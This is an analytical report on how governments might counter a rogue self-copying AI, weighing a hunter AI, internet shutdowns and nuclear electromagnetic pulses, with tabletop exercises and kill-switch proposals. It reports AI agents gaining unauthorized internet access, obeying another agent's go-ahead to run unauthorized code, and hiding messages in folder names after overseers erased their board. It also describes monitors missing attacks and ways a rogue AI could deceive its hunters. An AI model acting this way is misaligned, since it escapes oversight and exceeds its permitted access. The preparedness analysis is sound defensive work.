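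Such mistakes would multiply because a hunter AI would have to search so many computers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it checks a billion machines, of which 100,000 are infected. It detects 99 percent of the infections and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the healthy machines. It would then flag 99,000 infected machines and about a million healthy ones, so about ten of every eleven machines it attacked would be healthy. A hunter AI would therefore need an extremely low rate of false alarms.

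The hunter AI could also escape control, and people might be slow to stop it even if they could. An OpenAI team saw signs of unauthorized messages and internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were misusing an internal service, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. After the attack, OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. That rule is sensible for a test, but pausing the hunter AI in an emergency would give the rogue AI time to recover, so the hunter AI's operators would have a strong reason to let it continue.

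The rogue AI might defeat the hunter AI by deceiving it rather than destroying it. OpenAI found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. A rogue AI could similarly pose as another copy of the hunter AI or as its human commander. Operators could require a digital signature on every order, but this would not help if the rogue AI captured a copy of the hunter AI that could sign orders.

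Decoys could also mislead a hunter AI. SANS recommends that companies set up fake credentials and systems, because AI agents have trouble telling them from real ones. A rogue AI could use the same trick to waste the hunter AI's time or direct it at healthy machines. The rogue AI could also reuse whatever the hunter AI left behind. The agents that gained control of the OpenAI research cluster on July 19 were helped by access materials that earlier agents had left behind.

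Finally, somebody could steal a hunter AI before anyone needed it. Vermeer does not list this risk, but Zhuo and colleagues warn that even models with restricted access can leak. The clearest precedent is from April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency. A month later, criminals used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

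Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before WannaCry, so organizations that installed it in time were protected from attacks that used that flaw. A stolen hunter AI would be harder to defend against, because it could look for new flaws after the known ones were fixed. A rogue AI that obtained a copy could also practice against it before facing the original.

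## How it compares with an internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse

A hunter AI would have to beat the rogue AI on each machine. An internet shutdown would cut the connections the rogue AI uses to spread, and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would destroy the hardware it runs on. People depend on the same connections and hardware, so both measures would do great damage even if they worked.

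### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion in or near space produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or HEMP. Vermeer concentrates on the very fast first part of the pulse, which induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. A slower part follows and can wreck power grids, but he treats that mainly as collateral damage. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna and could permanently damage small components connected to it. A bigger warhead would not help much, because the field levels off near that strength.

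The damage this would do in practice is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, so the same antenna inside it would pick up only about 50 volts. Masonry and concrete give weaker but still significant protection. Large computing facilities, the most likely targets, may be especially well shielded. Vermeer thinks the real effects probably can't be known unless somebody sets off a pulse.

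The strong part of the field also covers a fairly small area. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but only the 100,000 or so directly below it would receive more than 75 percent of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. At that rate, covering all of the world's land would take about 1,500. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. A rogue AI could use the gaps to move to places the pulses had not yet reached.

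An electromagnetic pulse is more practical against a short list of data centers, and Vermeer assumes that the United States could find enough weapons for that. But cutting the power to those data centers would usually be better. The exception is in a country that refuses to cooperate, where a nuclear explosion overhead would also be most likely to start a war.

The pulse would also have to hurt the rogue AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people might have destroyed their own power and communications for little gain. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate. Vermeer warns that without communication and a credible signal of intent, the pulse would look to them exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all these conditions could hold.

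### An internet shutdown

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, which governments could combine.

**Routing.** The internet consists of many separately run networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the large companies that run its backbone withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. If it compelled only the American companies, it might be able to cut off just the United States.

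The domain name system translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organizations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes the domain name system the easier target, but other servers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. A rogue AI could also store the numerical addresses and use those instead of names.

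**Physical connections.** Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 exchange points, and more than 600 submarine cables are active or planned. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything on any useful timescale. But disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would still carry some.

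A partial shutdown could slow a rogue AI's spread a great deal by reducing the capacity available for copying it. The 119-gigabyte Qwen model from the self-copying experiment would take about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, but about 26 hours at ten megabits per second. The shutdown would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, because a short message needs hardly any capacity.

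In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents got around a lost connection on a small scale. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that its agents had been misusing, which erased their message board. By July 8, the agents had regained internet access through the rebuilt service and made a new board, where they hid messages in folder names. This supports Vermeer's suspicion that a capable AI would find other routes, although the agents had a much easier task than a rogue AI would have after a global shutdown, because the service they exploited was still online.

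None of these methods would remove any copies of the rogue AI. People would still have to remove them separately, and organize that work without the internet.

### The three measures side by side

The table combines Vermeer's assessment with the problems that earlier sections found for hunter AI.

| | Hunter AI | Internet shutdown | HEMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain or eradicate? | Eradicate, if it can reach every copy | Contain | Eradicate where it destroys the hardware; otherwise weaken |
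| Collateral damage | Probably the least, unless it attacks healthy machines or escapes control | Severe harm to finance, public safety, industry and other services, increasing with time | Massive, especially to power grids, with a risk of nuclear war |
| Whose cooperation it needs | Owners, software companies and foreign governments, unless it breaks in | Most backbone companies, all 12 root server operators, or staff at hundreds of sites | Nobody's to launch, but other nuclear powers must not retaliate |
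| Chief way of failing | It misses copies that then multiply, or loses to the rogue AI | The rogue AI finds other routes | Shielded machines survive and human infrastructure does not |
| Does it exist today? | No public sign of one | The means exist in part, but nobody has central control | Warheads exist, but perhaps not enough suitable ones, and the effect is uncertain |

Hunter AI compares well partly because it is the least developed of the three. Engineers know how the internet and nuclear weapons work, so Vermeer could list specific obstacles to using them. Nobody has a hunter AI design to examine in the same way, and a real one would probably have problems no one has thought of yet.

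### Which measure should come first

Vermeer doesn't think any of the measures would be enough alone, and suggests combining them in layers. In his example, the AI tools attack the rogue AI first, an internet shutdown then limits its ability to spread and coordinate, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is the last resort. He doesn't explain why the AI tools should go before the shutdown. Gruetzemacher proposes roughly the reverse order, with containment, including any network cuts, coming before neutralization. The networks would stay down until the authorities had verified that the threat was gone, because dormant copies could otherwise start up again.

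The best reason for Vermeer's order is that a hunter AI needs the network to reach infected machines, receive orders, and draw on the data centers that are its main advantage. A copy of the rogue AI, however, can survive a shutdown by staying where it is.

In the invented example from earlier, the rogue AI's copies doubled each day and the hunter AI then removed 60 percent of them. Their number therefore changed by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 a day, which means it was falling. Suppose a shutdown slows the copies' growth to 20 percent a day but also reduces the hunter AI's removals to 10 percent. The factor becomes 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the number of copies grows. The shutdown would speed up the clean-up only if the hunter AI could still remove more than a third of the copies each day.

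But a shutdown would greatly slow the growth of the copies that the hunter AI can't reach. Growing at 20 percent a day, the 1,000 protected copies in the example would reach about 6,200 in ten days, instead of more than a million. This would give governments more time to negotiate access to the remaining machines, which is a strong argument for Gruetzemacher's order.

A compromise might be to install the hunter AI as widely as possible and then divide the internet into regions. People could clean each region while it was cut off, check it and reconnect it only to other clean regions. This would take a lot of preparation, because the hunter AI would need enough computing power in every region to work without outside help. The checks would also have to be very good, since one missed copy of the rogue AI could reinfect every reconnected region.

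HEMP should come last, whether a government tries a hunter AI or an internet shutdown first. It would still be an option if a hunter AI failed, but using it first would make a hunter AI hard to fall back on. The pulse could destroy the hunter AI's data centers and the power and communications its operators need, while the machines most likely to survive would be the shielded ones that a well-prepared rogue AI would have chosen.

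### Whether a hunter AI would look like an attack

Vermeer discusses foreign retaliation only for HEMP, but a hunter AI could provoke it too. Another government would see an American hunter AI as foreign software that broke into computers, resisted removal and deleted files. If the rogue AI had spread to that country's military networks, the hunter AI would have to follow it there. The government might reasonably suspect the United States of using the emergency to spy on its forces or disable them. The rogue AI could encourage this suspicion by making its own attacks look like the hunter AI's work.

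A hunter AI would still be less likely than a nuclear explosion to start a war immediately. Leaders who think a nuclear attack is underway may have only minutes to respond, whereas software usually takes hours or days to spread. That leaves the United States time to explain, but the other government would have to believe the explanation. Letting other countries inspect the hunter AI in advance could make the explanation more credible, but each country that received a copy would give the rogue AI another place to steal it from.

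The two governments would also need a reliable way to talk. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

### What officials and analysts wanted in a crisis

RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercises with a simulated National Security Council show how much depends on who people think is responsible for an attack. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour scenario with four groups, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts.

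In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The players wanted very different responses depending on the culprit. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to act assertively to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard, so they wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. Chinese officials who found an American hunter AI in their networks would face a similar choice.

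Participants in all four runs said cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and that a back channel set up beforehand would help. One group pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications by then, so the channel would need to be separate and secure.

All four groups also wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything. They doubted that the US government could do this, because it would need to know which systems were at risk and work with the companies that built and ran them. They wanted a detailed plan in place before the crisis. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found a related gap in the lack of clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

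Every group also wanted to attack the rogue AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A hunter AI would be another way to attack it, and some players in every run thought that defending against AI cyberattacks would probably require AI. The exercises suggest what people in charge might ask for, but can't show whether it would work. The scenario also revealed the attacker's identity to the players after a week, and a real rogue AI might hide its identity for longer.

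### What AI companies can already shut down

By 2026, AI companies were building the kind of targeted shutdown that the players wanted, but only for their own systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one introduced after the Hugging Face incident. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, and the 30-minute limit described earlier begins. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for whatever it covers.

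OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity, and up to an hour could pass before anyone pauses the model. In the self-copying experiment, the AI needed a little under an hour on average to break into each new machine and start a copy there. A model could therefore escape before being paused, which may be one reason OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

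A shutdown procedure also depends on noticing the problem. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, half escaped detection in all ten trials and only eight were caught every time.

A company can quickly switch off a model on its own servers once it decides to. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling them for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, thinks the government had to improvise because it had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), he argues for a bill to create such options, which he introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran.

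The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their most expensive models from running. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict a model or shut it down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. These incidents include a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, a step toward copying itself elsewhere. But a company can't carry out a shutdown order on computers it doesn't control. Both self-copying experiments used open-weight models, which the developer can't switch off once people have downloaded them.

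Controls built into chips could reach further. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with valid authorization. In principle, such chips could stop a rogue AI on a stranger's computer without anyone breaking into it. But the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require them, and engineers would have to make the existing technology much harder to circumvent. The requirement also wouldn't affect chips already in use, and the model behind the experimental worm needed only one ordinary GPU.
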